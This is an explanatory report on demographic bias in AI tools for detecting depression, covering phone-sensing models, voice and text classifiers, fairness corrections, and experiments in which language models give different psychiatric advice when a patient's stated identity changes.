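| Insured | 47% | Uninsured | 47% |
| White | 49% | Black | 48% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 50% | Aged 65 to 74 | 46% |
| Men | 52% | Women | 52% |

More often than not, a depressed person with a job scored lower than a healthy person without one. A service that used these scores would tend to spend its time on healthy people who were poor or out of work and overlook depressed people who were better off. It would also tend to overlook depressed men, who are already less likely than women to seek treatment.

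After adjusting for the other characteristics, Adler and colleagues found that average predicted risk differed between groups by no more than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference was enough to change how people ranked because the model's scores barely separated them. Within some groups, the model ranked people no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 among Black participants and 0.46 among those with the lowest incomes.

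If poorer people are depressed more often, the trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues proved may explain part of this pattern. But base rates matched the ranking errors in only some groups. The behaviours the model relied on are better evidence of a fault in it.

### Behaviours that change meaning

Adler and colleagues worked out how each behaviour affected the model's score, then checked how the same behaviour related to depression within each group. More morning phone use and more mobility generally lowered the model's risk score, but in some groups they were associated with higher risk. The table shows the change in the odds of depression for each standard deviation increase in the behaviour, converted from the regression coefficients.

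| Behaviour | Odds of depression lower | Odds of depression higher |
|---|---|---|
| Morning phone use | Aged 18 to 25: 54% lower | Aged 65 to 74: 82% higher |
| Regular daily movement | Employed: 15% lower | On disability: 55% higher |
| Time divided evenly between places | Income $60,000 to $99,999: 29% lower | Income under $20,000: 42% higher |
| Time on the move | Insured: 14% lower | Uninsured: 38% higher |

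People with little money may travel for stressful reasons, such as sorting out benefits. Much of the data also comes from the pandemic, when people in low-paid essential jobs had to go out and risk infection, so the reversal for mobility might be weaker in ordinary times.

These figures are uncertain, partly because only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74 and 43 were uninsured. With more than thirty behaviours and about two dozen groups to compare, some reversals will also appear by chance. The mobility result is more convincing than the phone use result because it recurs among people who were poor, uninsured or on disability, although many people will belong to more than one of these groups.

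Other research suggests that low mobility is an ambiguous marker. Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, note that studies have linked it to every psychiatric diagnosis investigated, and depression to both more and less screen time. In their sample of 557 adults, people with more physical complaints and people with more depression and anxiety walked less, to almost the same degree. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, add unemployment, unsafe streets, bad weather and personal choice as possible causes of low mobility.

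An invented example shows what this does to a tool. Three people have each visited four places in the past two weeks.

| | Places visited in an earlier fortnight | Places visited in the latest fortnight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift worker | 12 | 4 | Has moved to nights and sleeps through the day |
| Retired person | 4 | 4 | Has followed the same routine for years |
| Depressed person | 12 | 4 | Has stopped seeing friends |

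A model that uses only data from the latest fortnight will treat all three people alike. If it flags them, two of the three flags are false alarms, and if it doesn't, it misses the person who is ill. Comparing each person with their own past clears the retired person, but the shift worker still looks just like the depressed one, and someone has to ask them to tell the two apart. Elbarbary and Shoib (2026), in *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry*, suggest letting patients label their own data, which would let the shift worker record the new hours before anyone acted on a flag.

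### Why more data does not repair the marker

In Adler's study, the regression coefficient for location entropy was −0.34 for middle-income participants, meaning that those who divided their time more evenly between places were less often depressed. For the lowest-income participants, it was +0.35. A simple model trained on a sample that is 80% middle-income and 20% low-income would learn a coefficient near the weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.34) + 0.2 × 0.35, or about −0.20. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise, but it would still have the wrong sign for the low-income group. With equal numbers from each group, the coefficient would be close to zero and the marker would be useless for both.

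More cases would have helped the suicide models, but Adler and colleagues found no sign in the phone data that the model worked better for groups with more participants.

Developers could give the model each person's demographic group, but that helps only if a behaviour means the same thing across the group. Knowing that someone has a low income, for example, doesn't establish why they are out, because some people on low incomes are out seeing friends. Adler and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographic information did not improve predictions, and they suggest building separate models for narrower populations with more similar habits.

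Models also tend to fail when developers use them on a new population. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which predictions from location data were much worse in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. *PULSE* (2026) describes GLOBEM, a benchmark that ran 18 algorithms on four sets of phone and wearable data. When researchers trained an algorithm on one set and tested it on another, many of the results for depression were near chance. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports that general models of mood had low accuracy, and that their accuracy varied with people's demographics and with how depressed they were.

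### Comparing people with their own past

The usual reply is that a model should learn one person's habits and look for departures from them, so that a retired person's quiet fortnight counts as normal. With a personalised model, Adler and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68, but assuming that each participant's first questionnaire result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80. Personalising a model usually requires at least one questionnaire from the person anyway, so a useful model has to do better than that assumption.

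In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) followed 24 Colorado students for up to a year. They predicted daily ratings of mood and stress and reported R², the share of variation in the ratings that a model explains. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

The general model explained 14% to 38% of the variation when the same students appeared in the training and test data. For students who were not in the training data, R² was between −0.11 and 0.01. A second model, which also received each student's identity, explained 18% to 49% of the variation. A third, which received the identity but no phone data, explained 17% to 50%. Almost all the benefit of personalisation therefore came from differences in how happy or stressed students generally were. Models fitted to one student at a time did slightly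 worse in testing than predicting that student's average, perhaps because there was too little data on each student.

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable test. Fifteen German patients with recurrent depression wore a smartwatch, used a phone app and rated two symptoms from 0 to 10 every evening for up to a year. The researchers fitted separate models for each of the 11 patients with enough data. They trained each model on at least 60 days and tested it on the weeks that followed, which is how a clinic would have to use such a model.

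The linear models were more accurate than the patient's own average for 8 of the 11 patients. For six of those eight, the prediction error fell by less than a quarter of a point on the 20-point total, and for the other two it fell by more than half a point. No patient's model met the accuracy target that the researchers had set in advance, so they replaced it with a test of whether the model was better than the average at all. The models also used the date and the number of days elapsed, which the average did not, so some of the improvement may have come from those inputs rather than from the sensor data.

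No single type of data was most important for every patient. That supports the argument for personal models, but it also means developers can't assume that a marker that works for one patient will work for another. Schreynemackers and colleagues add that a signal's meaning can change within one person as treatment, seasons and routines change. The shift worker's move to nights is an example.

Phone data may be more useful alongside questionnaires. *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (2025) combined location data with a single questionnaire from the start of treatment. Its predictions of whether patients would improve were about as good as those from repeated questionnaires, with F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, of up to 0.67 and 0.69. Patients could therefore have fewer questionnaires to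 fill in. But most of the predictive power may come from the first questionnaire. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, predicted two-week symptom changes in 95 Korean adults with an AUC of 0.74 for depression, and performance fell substantially when they removed the starting symptom score.

Personal models also need weeks or months of a person's own ratings before they can predict anything. They might help someone already in treatment, but they can't find depression in a person who has never reported any symptoms.

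### Agreeing to continuous sensing

Answering each question in a questionnaire reminds people what they are disclosing, but a sensing app collects data without that reminder. *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals’ Perspectives* describes this kind of collection as easy to forget and hard to avoid. Under the protocol for *The Google Health Digital Well-Being Study*, people take a quiz on the consent form before they join and then get a daily notification reminding them that they are taking part.

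People may also not foresee what others can infer from their data. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, interviewed 58 people with psychosis in the United Kingdom about a proposed monitoring system. Some participants worried that location and message data could reveal drug use, an affair, their sex lives or an abusive relationship. Twenty were uneasy about location tracking, while 25 had few concerns about any sensing. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, a paper on dementia, argues that people should have a right not to know what their data suggests.

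Some participants expected to change their behaviour. One said they would feel they had to go out on some days just so the data showed it. This would limit that person's freedom and make the marker unreliable, because a walk taken to satisfy a clinician is weak evidence of mood.

The data also covers people who never consented to its collection. Call logs include the person on the other end, and the research app in *m-Path* can record nearby Bluetooth devices, many of which belong to other people.

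Illness complicates consent further because, as Elbarbary and Shoib point out, a person may be least able to make decisions when monitoring would be most useful. They propose advance directives, in which patients say while well how a service may use their data during a crisis. The interviews show why one rule would not suit everyone. One participant thought they would probably agree to share more when very unwell, while another decided each day whether to wear a smartwatch, based partly on how paranoid they felt. If paranoia makes someone take the watch off, data collection stops just as a relapse may be starting.

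### Separate and renewable permission

Several proposals would replace a single signature with a set of choices. *The Role of Data Type and Recipient* recommends separate permission for each type of data, purpose and recipient. Some interviewees in Eisner and colleagues' study wanted a pause button, or a filter that would let the system use their location without showing it to clinicians. When asked how often a service should renew consent, interviewees most often said monthly.

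O'Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026), in *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, worry that repeated requests for consent will tire people out. They propose one broad agreement that lets people choose permissions and pause or withdraw, with a new request when researchers want to use the data in a new AI model. Withdrawing would keep a person's data out of future models but would not remove it from models already trained, where removal may be difficult.

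Funk, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and acceptability of collecting passive phone usage and sensor data*, measured how many people would share phone data when asked for permission for each kind separately. They asked 1,164 newly qualified American doctors, all already in a mental health study, to share five kinds of iPhone data, each with its own explanation and yes-or-no choice. About 60% agreed to share at least one kind, and 94% of those were still sharing two months later.

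Fewer people opted to share their frequently visited locations than any other type of data. This is a problem for developers because, according to O'Dea and colleagues, movement data has shown the strongest and most consistent links with depressive symptoms. But Apple's system presented the choices alphabetically, with location last, so some people may have declined because they were tired of answering.

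The loss was also uneven. Among White doctors, 67% agreed to share some data, compared with 54% of Asian doctors and 52% of those from other groups under-represented in medicine. White doctors made up 52% of the people asked and 57% of those who shared data. No such gap had appeared when the same doctors joined the main study. Funk and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but suggest that experience of discrimination may make people warier of surveillance. Researchers need enough people from these groups to find out whether a marker means something different for them, although recruiting more would not fix a marker that does.

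Researchers can avoid losing sensor data by making sensing compulsory. In *Recruitment and Retention in Remote Research*, early participants could stay in the study without sharing sensor data, but later recruits had to share data from two motion sensors. This gives more complete data on those who join but excludes anyone who objects.

Compulsory renewal could lose far more participants than separate permission. If 90% of the remaining participants renewed each month, only 28% would be left after a year. A standing right to change one's mind would probably lose far fewer. O'Dea and colleagues describe a biobank whose participants could revise their choices online at any time. Few did, though participants valued the option. Such a right is of little use to someone who has forgotten that the app is running, so it would need regular reminders like those in the Google study.

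## Detecting depression from voice and writing

Depressed people tend to speak more slowly than others, pause for longer and use the word "I" more often. Voice and text classifiers search phone calls, interviews and social media posts for such markers. But pauses and pronouns can have causes other than depression, and frequent use of "I", the best-known written marker, seems to indicate depression in White Americans but not in Black Americans.

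### What the classifiers measure

Developers traditionally build voice classifiers by measuring chosen properties of the sound, such as pitch, loudness, pauses and small irregularities in the voice. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard sets of measurements with a newer method. One set, mel frequency cepstral coefficients, summarises how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies, on a scale that imitates human hearing. The other, eGeMAPS, has 88 measurements of pitch, loudness and tone. The newer method uses wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learned from recorded speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. The network turns each moment of a recording into a long list of numbers, and developers train a classifier on those lists.

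Classifiers that use learned representations are often more accurate, but it is hard to tell what any one number in a representation stands for. A classifier may be relying on the speaker's sex or age, which both affect the voice, rather than on signs of illness.

Simple text classifiers count words in categories, such as first-person pronouns or words for negative emotions. Other classifiers use a language model such as BERT to turn each passage into numbers that reflect the words' context. Developers can also give a transcript to a large language model and ask it whether the speaker is depressed.

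### How small the data sets are

Much of this research relies on few people. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which about 80% of speech studies of mood disorders were pilot or feasibility studies, with 1 to 73 participants. *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models* had 52 participants, all from one site.

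The best-known shared data set, DAIC-WOZ, contains interviews with 189 people by a virtual character called Ellie. It includes recordings, transcripts and each person's PHQ-8 score, which serves as the label. Two recent papers report different numbers of depressed participants. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports 42 among 186 participants, while *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 57 among all 189. The three people left out of the first count could account for at most 3 of the 15 extra cases.

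Depression is common in Alzheimer's disease and shares symptoms with it, so a tool that could distinguish the two would be useful. Gulzar and colleagues tested models on recordings of 229 people describing a drawing, 139 of whom had cognitive impairment. Their best model for detecting depression among the impaired participants had a balanced accuracy of 61%, where guessing gives 50%, and identified 40% of those who were depressed. Gulzar and colleagues cite earlier studies of recordings from the same collection that reported accuracies of 77% and 91%. Results that vary this much between methods and samples don't reliably show how well a tool would work in a clinic.

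Gulzar and colleagues considered the depression models too weak to test for bias, so they audited the detection of cognitive impairment instead. The audited model, built on wav2vec 2.0, wrongly flagged 32% of healthy women and 14% of healthy men. After the data were balanced by diagnosis and gender, it still wrongly flagged 27% of healthy women. The AUC was 0.77 for women and 0.82 for men, and the researchers conclude from this that the features themselves are less informative about women. That may be true, but the balanced data set had only 156 people, so chance could easily produce an AUC gap of that size.

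### Training a classifier to be fair

Junias and colleagues trained a text classifier called Mental-RoBERTa on the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. With ordinary training, it detected depression in 53% of depressed women and 39% of depressed men. It detected depression in 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed Black participants and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants.

The researchers then tried two changes to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over everyone, so a small group has little influence. A worst-group loss counts only the group for which the model is currently doing worst. A fairness-regularised loss keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest gap between any two groups:

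total loss = ordinary loss + λ × largest gap in loss between groups

The number λ sets the weight given to the gap. The table gives the results by race, with false positive rates calculated from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

| Training | | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sensitivity | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| | False positive rate | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Worst-group loss | Sensitivity | 74% | 88% | 63% |
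| | False positive rate | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Fairness-regularised loss | Sensitivity | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| | False positive rate | 85% | 84% | 84% |

The fairness-regularised model treats the groups almost identically because it flags nearly everyone. Junias and colleagues chose λ to minimise the gap in sensitivity, and a model that flags everyone has no gap. The worst-group loss gave a more useful result, though it found fewer depressed White participants and raised more false alarms in every group. The Hispanic figures are averages over repeated trials with the same three depressed people, so they are weak evidence about Hispanic patients in general.

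The paper's fairness score misses part of this problem because it does not account for false alarms. Junias and colleagues call the score equalised odds, but they calculate it as one minus the difference in sensitivity between two groups. That is the weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity.

The same problem affects their tests of GPT-4o-mini, a large language model. They gave it one, three or five labelled interviews as examples and asked it to classify the others. Some prompts also listed language patterns linked to depression, and some added an instruction to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes.

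| Prompt | Fairness score | Sensitivity, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, plain | 0.93 | 74% / 81% | 36% / 23% |
| Three examples, fairness instruction | 1.00 | 76% / 76% | 38% / 22% |
| Five examples, fairness instruction | 0.99 | 88% / 87% | 58% / 49% |

With three examples and the fairness instruction, the score was perfect, yet the model was much more likely to wrongly flag healthy men than healthy women. With five examples, it wrongly flagged about half of the healthy participants. The language model still found many more depressed people than Mental-RoBERTa did with ordinary training. With one example, its balanced accuracy was highest for Black participants, at 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants. Neither the instructions nor the extra examples consistently narrowed the racial gaps.

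### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from voice classifiers after training. In their training data, 38% of women and 24% of men were depressed, so a model could improve its predictions by learning that women are more likely to be depressed. Their method estimates what the model would predict from gender alone and subtracts it:

1. One network receives only the person's gender and learns to predict depression from it.
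2. A second network receives the voice recording as well as the gender.
3. The method combines the two networks' outputs into an ordinary prediction.
4. During training, it also learns a constant that stands in for the second network's output when there is no voice to hear. Combining this constant with the gender-only output gives the counterfactual prediction, which is what the model would guess knowing nothing but gender.
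5. For a new person, the method subtracts the counterfactual prediction from the ordinary one and uses what is left.

Suppose the gender-only network adds 0.5 to a woman's score and subtracts 0.5 from a man's, and the voice adds 1 point for both. Their ordinary scores are 1.5 and 0.5. If the constant is zero, their counterfactual scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and subtracting these from the ordinary scores leaves both people with 1. The real calculation also passes the sums through a curve, but the principle is the same. The subtraction cannot remove all of gender's effect, because the second network also receives gender as an input and can detect it from the pitch of the voice.

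The researchers tested the method with two kinds of voice model on 47 people, including seven depressed men and seven depressed women. They report that both models had higher accuracy and a smaller accuracy gap between men and women. Their published rates are precise enough to work out how many people each model classified correctly.

| | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
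|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| First model, after | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Second model, before | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Second model, after | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 | 3 |

With the method, each model classified one more person correctly, raising accuracy from 68% to 70% for the first and from 81% to 83% for the second. The first model found two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women. It had flagged women 2.6 times as often as men before and 0.72 times as often afterwards, so the method overcorrected. Hu and colleagues reasonably describe this as a more equitable range, but they also say the method improves detection for both genders. In this test, both models found fewer depressed women after the method was applied.

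A simpler correction brought the flagging rates closer to equal. When the researchers trained the first model on equal numbers of depressed and healthy men and women, the flagging ratio was 0.96, and the model misclassified one more person than it did with no correction.

Larger data sets show more clearly which corrections work. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) compared five correction methods in four populations, from 911 American adolescents to 461,033 British adults. The study used questionnaires and health data, not speech or text. Before correction, sensitivity was higher for women than for men by 41 percentage points among the adolescents, 17 in an American national survey and 11 in the British data.

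In the 32 comparisons by Dang and colleagues, deleting gender, income or another protected attribute was never the best method, presumably because other variables carry the same information. Reweighing, which Mosteiro and colleagues used on the Utrecht ward data, came first in 12. A method that Dang and colleagues devised came first in 18. It lowers the threshold for groups with low sensitivity until their sensitivity matches that of the whole population. Their ranking favours such a method because the ranking measures fairness only by the gap in sensitivity. They justify this by arguing that in primary care, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, which a clinician can correct. Correcting for one attribute often made the model less fair on another.

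### When "I" is a marker

All these corrections assume that the text or recording contains signs of depression in every group. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had completed the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half White, and the two groups were similar in age and proportion of women.

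White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but there was no such relationship among Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their usage varied about as much from person to person as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the difference. Words expressing self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging were also associated with depression only in White participants.

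As a hypothetical example, suppose "I" words make up 5% of a healthy White user's posts and 7% of a depressed White user's, but 6.5% of a Black user's posts whether or not the user is depressed. A tool that flags users above a threshold of either 6% or 6.8% would classify the White users correctly. But the 6% threshold would flag every Black user, and the 6.8% threshold would miss every depressed Black user.

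The usual remedy is to train on more data from the neglected group. Rai and colleagues trained separate models on similar amounts of text from each group and measured the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
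| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In one study, a model trained only on Black users' social media posts predicted depression better in White users than in Black users. The National Institutes of Health summary *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions* (2024) says the study calls for more inclusive data sets. More varied data may well be needed, but training on Black users' language did not help in this study.

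Psychologists often treat frequent use of "I" as a sign of inward attention, which may prolong depression. Rai and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how people think of themselves. They cite research finding that European Americans tend to see the self as independent, while Black Americans combine that view with one centred on their ties to others. Inward attention might then affect the two groups' use of pronouns differently. The study did not measure how participants saw themselves, so this explanation is a guess.

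De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, offers the simpler explanation that people who face discrimination may share their distress in private conversations rather than in public Facebook posts. Newer language models, trained on far more text, might also pick up signs that the older ones missed. The setting seems to matter, since *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* found the markers only in people's stories about bad experiences. GPT-4o-mini's high accuracy for Black participants in the DAIC-WOZ interviews also fits this explanation, although only nine of them were depressed.

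The questionnaire scores used as labels may also be inaccurate. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist quoted in Gupta's *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, says mounting evidence suggests that the standard questionnaire may not work well in some populations, such as Black men. If so, a model could appear to fail even when it detects depression correctly.

### Voice screening outside the laboratory

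Kintsugi, a Californian company, developed a tool that analyses how people speak and ignores what they say. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested it on 4,456 adults in the United States and Canada, after training it on 10,442 others. Three of the five authors worked for the company. Participants recruited through social media answered the question "How was your day?" in English for at least 25 seconds. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more counted as depression.

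Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 74%. Those figures exclude 920 people, about a fifth of the sample, for whom the tool produced no result and recommended further evaluation. If depressed people were as likely as others to be in that group, the tool flagged only about 57% of all depressed participants.

The positive predictive value was 69%, but about 45% of the volunteers scored above the threshold for depression, which Mazur and colleagues acknowledge inflates the figure. They put the share of Americans with a major depressive episode at 8.6%. At that base rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one in five flags would be correct. Recording quality could be another obstacle, since the researchers had to discard the audio of almost a third of otherwise eligible participants.

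| | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74% | 31% |
| Men | 59% | 16% |
| Black participants | 72% | 24% |
| White participants | 71% | 27% |

The tool missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women. Women made up 69% of the sample but 78% of the false positives, according to Mazur and colleagues' supplement. The model may separate depressed from healthy people about equally well in both genders but give men lower scores. If so, a lower threshold for men would make the error rates more similar. Assuming the scores of depressed and healthy men follow bell curves of equal width, raising men's sensitivity to the women's 74% would increase men's false positive rate from 16% to about 28%, close to the women's rate.

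The tool did about as well for Black participants as for White ones, which is encouraging after the Facebook study. Rai and colleagues had suggested that depression might show in Black people's tone or rate of speech even if it did not show in their words.

Real calls are a harder test than interviews with a virtual character, and they give better evidence. Karlin and colleagues, from the insurer Highmark Health and the voice company Ellipsis Health, used 2,007 recorded calls between members and case managers. Annotators removed the part where the case manager read out the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the model then analysed both sound and words. On 671 calls whose PHQ-9 scores Ellipsis had not seen, the AUC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72% for a score of 10 or more. However, 56% of these members scored 10 or more, and most were talking to a mental health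 case manager, so the result may not carry over to ordinary medical calls.

The evidence on fairness is weaker. Karlin and colleagues had no data on race. They report an AUC of exactly 0.81 in all 11 subgroups by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, including one with only 51 people. Groups that small almost never give identical results, so Karlin and colleagues may have repeated the overall figure by mistake. A different measure of how closely predicted scores matched actual ones was 0.61 among the least socially vulnerable members and 0.44 among the most vulnerable.

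Members had agreed to have their calls recorded for quality and training purposes, but few are likely to have expected the calls to be used to test a depression detector. The review board classed the project as quality improvement and exempted it from further oversight. Kintsugi also planned to run its software in the background. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's founder, Chang, described software that listens during a call, alerts the clinician and is "invisible to the patient". Chang presented this as an advantage, but patients who do not know about the software cannot refuse it or tell the clinician that a cold is affecting their voice.

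Neither validation study measured whether patients got better care. Chang's slides include a customer's report of a 19-fold return on its investment, but that doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

To get closer to a clinical diagnosis, Kintsugi planned to compare the tool with clinicians' structured interviews in a study of 1,000 adults, according to DecenTrialz's *Study Evaluating the Kintsugi Voice Device for Detecting Moderate to Severe Depression* (2025). The slides describe the tool as validated in this study but give no results from it. According to the slides, screening would still improve greatly if the tool returned no result for 35% of patients, because fewer than 4% of primary care visits now include any screening. This is a reasonable argument for using an imperfect tool if clinics can follow up false alarms and do not treat a negative result as reassurance.

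The company closed in early 2026. Hart's *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026) reports that it had failed to get FDA clearance in time. It had sought clearance through the De Novo route, for new kinds of device. The slides refer to a De Novo submission, but Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) says the company never filed one, despite four years of talks with the agency and $16 million spent on regulatory work. Its closure therefore does not mean the FDA reviewed the tool and found it inaccurate.

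In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company would release its core work as open source. Researchers can now examine a commercial voice model directly, for example to find out why it misses so many men. Mazur and colleagues had intended the tool only as an aid for qualified clinicians, but the company can no longer control who runs the model, on whose voice, or with what threshold.

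## Language models shown the same patient with a different identity

Voice and text classifiers have to infer a person's sex or race from indirect signs, but people often state such details to a chatbot. A clinician may paste in a case history that describes a 30-year-old Black woman, and someone asking for advice may mention being gay or homeless. Researchers can measure the effect of such a detail by changing it and keeping the rest of the case the same.

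### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short written description of a patient. Researchers make copies that differ only in the patient's identity, for example by changing "White" to "Black", and ask a language model the same question about each copy. If the answers differ consistently, the change of identity must be the cause. Comparisons between real patients are less clean because no two people have exactly the same symptoms, history and notes.

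One pair of answers proves little because a language model picks its words partly at random. If a model recommended a psychiatric assessment in 12 of 20 answers about a gay man and 8 of 20 about a straight man, the gap could easily be due to chance. Chance would almost never produce the same percentages in 2,000 answers about each man. Liu, Zheng and colleagues sent every version of a case to each model 25 times in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025). Other researchers lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, so that it gives nearly the same answer each time.

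Testing a language model this way is much easier than auditing a suicide score, because a vignette study can produce thousands of answers about any group, even a small one. But a study that uses only three cases provides evidence about only those cases, however many answers it collects.

A different answer for a different identity can also be correct. Suppose a description fits anorexia 15 times better than it fits depression. In group A, depression is 10 times as common as anorexia, and in group B it is 20 times as common. Anorexia is the more likely diagnosis in group A, by 15 to 10, and depression is more likely in group B, by 20 to 15. A careful doctor could therefore be right to give two patients with identical descriptions different diagnoses. A language model, however, learns how common an illness is from text that contains clinicians' past mistakes about who gets which illness. The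 experiment shows that identity changed the answer, but it does not show whether that change was justified.

Vignette experiments that change only a patient's identity label can also miss bias, because real patients differ in other ways. Black and White Facebook users expressed depression differently in Rai and colleagues' study, and a clinician may write different notes about two patients with the same illness. A model whose output doesn't change with the word "Black" can still respond to those differences. A vignette experiment can also exaggerate bias if it states the patient's race and income more prominently than real notes would.

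### Psychiatric assessments for emergency patients

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published an experiment of this kind in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case.

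The models occasionally changed their advice on how urgent a case was, which tests to run, how to treat the patient and whether a mental health evaluation was needed. They suggested CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often suggested no further testing for low-income patients. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation when a case described the patient as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical need.

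The study's most quoted result is that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People*, an article on a website critical of psychiatry, quotes this wording from the researchers. The ratio therefore compares the models' advice with what the cases required, not with the advice given for straight patients.

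Suppose, for illustration, that 4 in 100 patients need a mental health assessment. A model recommends one for 20 in 100 when it has no information about their identity, and for 27 in 100 when the case describes them as gay. The model then recommends assessments for gay patients 6.75 times as often as they need them, but only 1.35 times as often as for patients with no stated identity. Most of the excess in this example arises because the model refers too many patients regardless of identity. The six-to-seven figure alone isn't enough to determine how much of the real excess was due to the label.

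*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that gives the more useful comparison. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote 100 cases of gastroenterology clinic patients, and two senior specialists checked them. Each case had one version with no stated identity and 33 with different identities. In June 2025, ten models answered four questions about every version, including whether the patient needed an endoscopy and whether to refer them for mental health care.

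The mental health question produced large and frequent differences. The researchers report odds ratios, which divide the odds of a referral for one group by the odds for patients with no stated identity. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if a model referred 20% of patients with no stated identity.

| Identity in the case | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Referred, if 20% without a label |
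|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 (1.33–1.99) | 29% |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 (1.23–1.84) | 27% |
| Low income | 1.49 (1.21–1.82) | 27% |
| Unemployed | 1.48 (1.21–1.81) | 27% |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 (1.18–1.77) | 26% |

These effects are much smaller than a ratio of six or seven suggests, but both results could be right, as the invented example shows. Three of the five authors also worked on the emergency study, so this is not an independent replication. Levartovsky and colleagues used only one wording for their questions. They also did not compare the ten models with one another, so a few models may account for most of the effect.

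Some of the extra referrals may be reasonable. Transgender veterans have a high suicide rate, for example, and a homeless patient may well want support. But a referral is harmful if a doctor takes it as a sign that the patient's bowel symptoms are psychological and stops looking for a physical cause.

Prompting GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, to give fairer answers reduced bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF. People who consult a chatbot themselves can also leave out their identity, or ask twice and compare the answers. Patients can't do either when a clinician types in their history, and they may never learn that a model processed it.

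### The diagnosis a model suggests

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences in psychiatric diagnosis, in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They created 192 patient identities by combining two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English and two kinds of location. They attached each identity to three clear descriptions of anorexia and three ambiguous ones, then asked ten models for a single diagnosis with no explanation.

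When the case was clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, with no practical difference by identity, but their answers varied greatly with race and ethnicity when it was ambiguous. In the table, the share of Asian patients diagnosed with depression is calculated from the overall rate.

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
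| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 16% |

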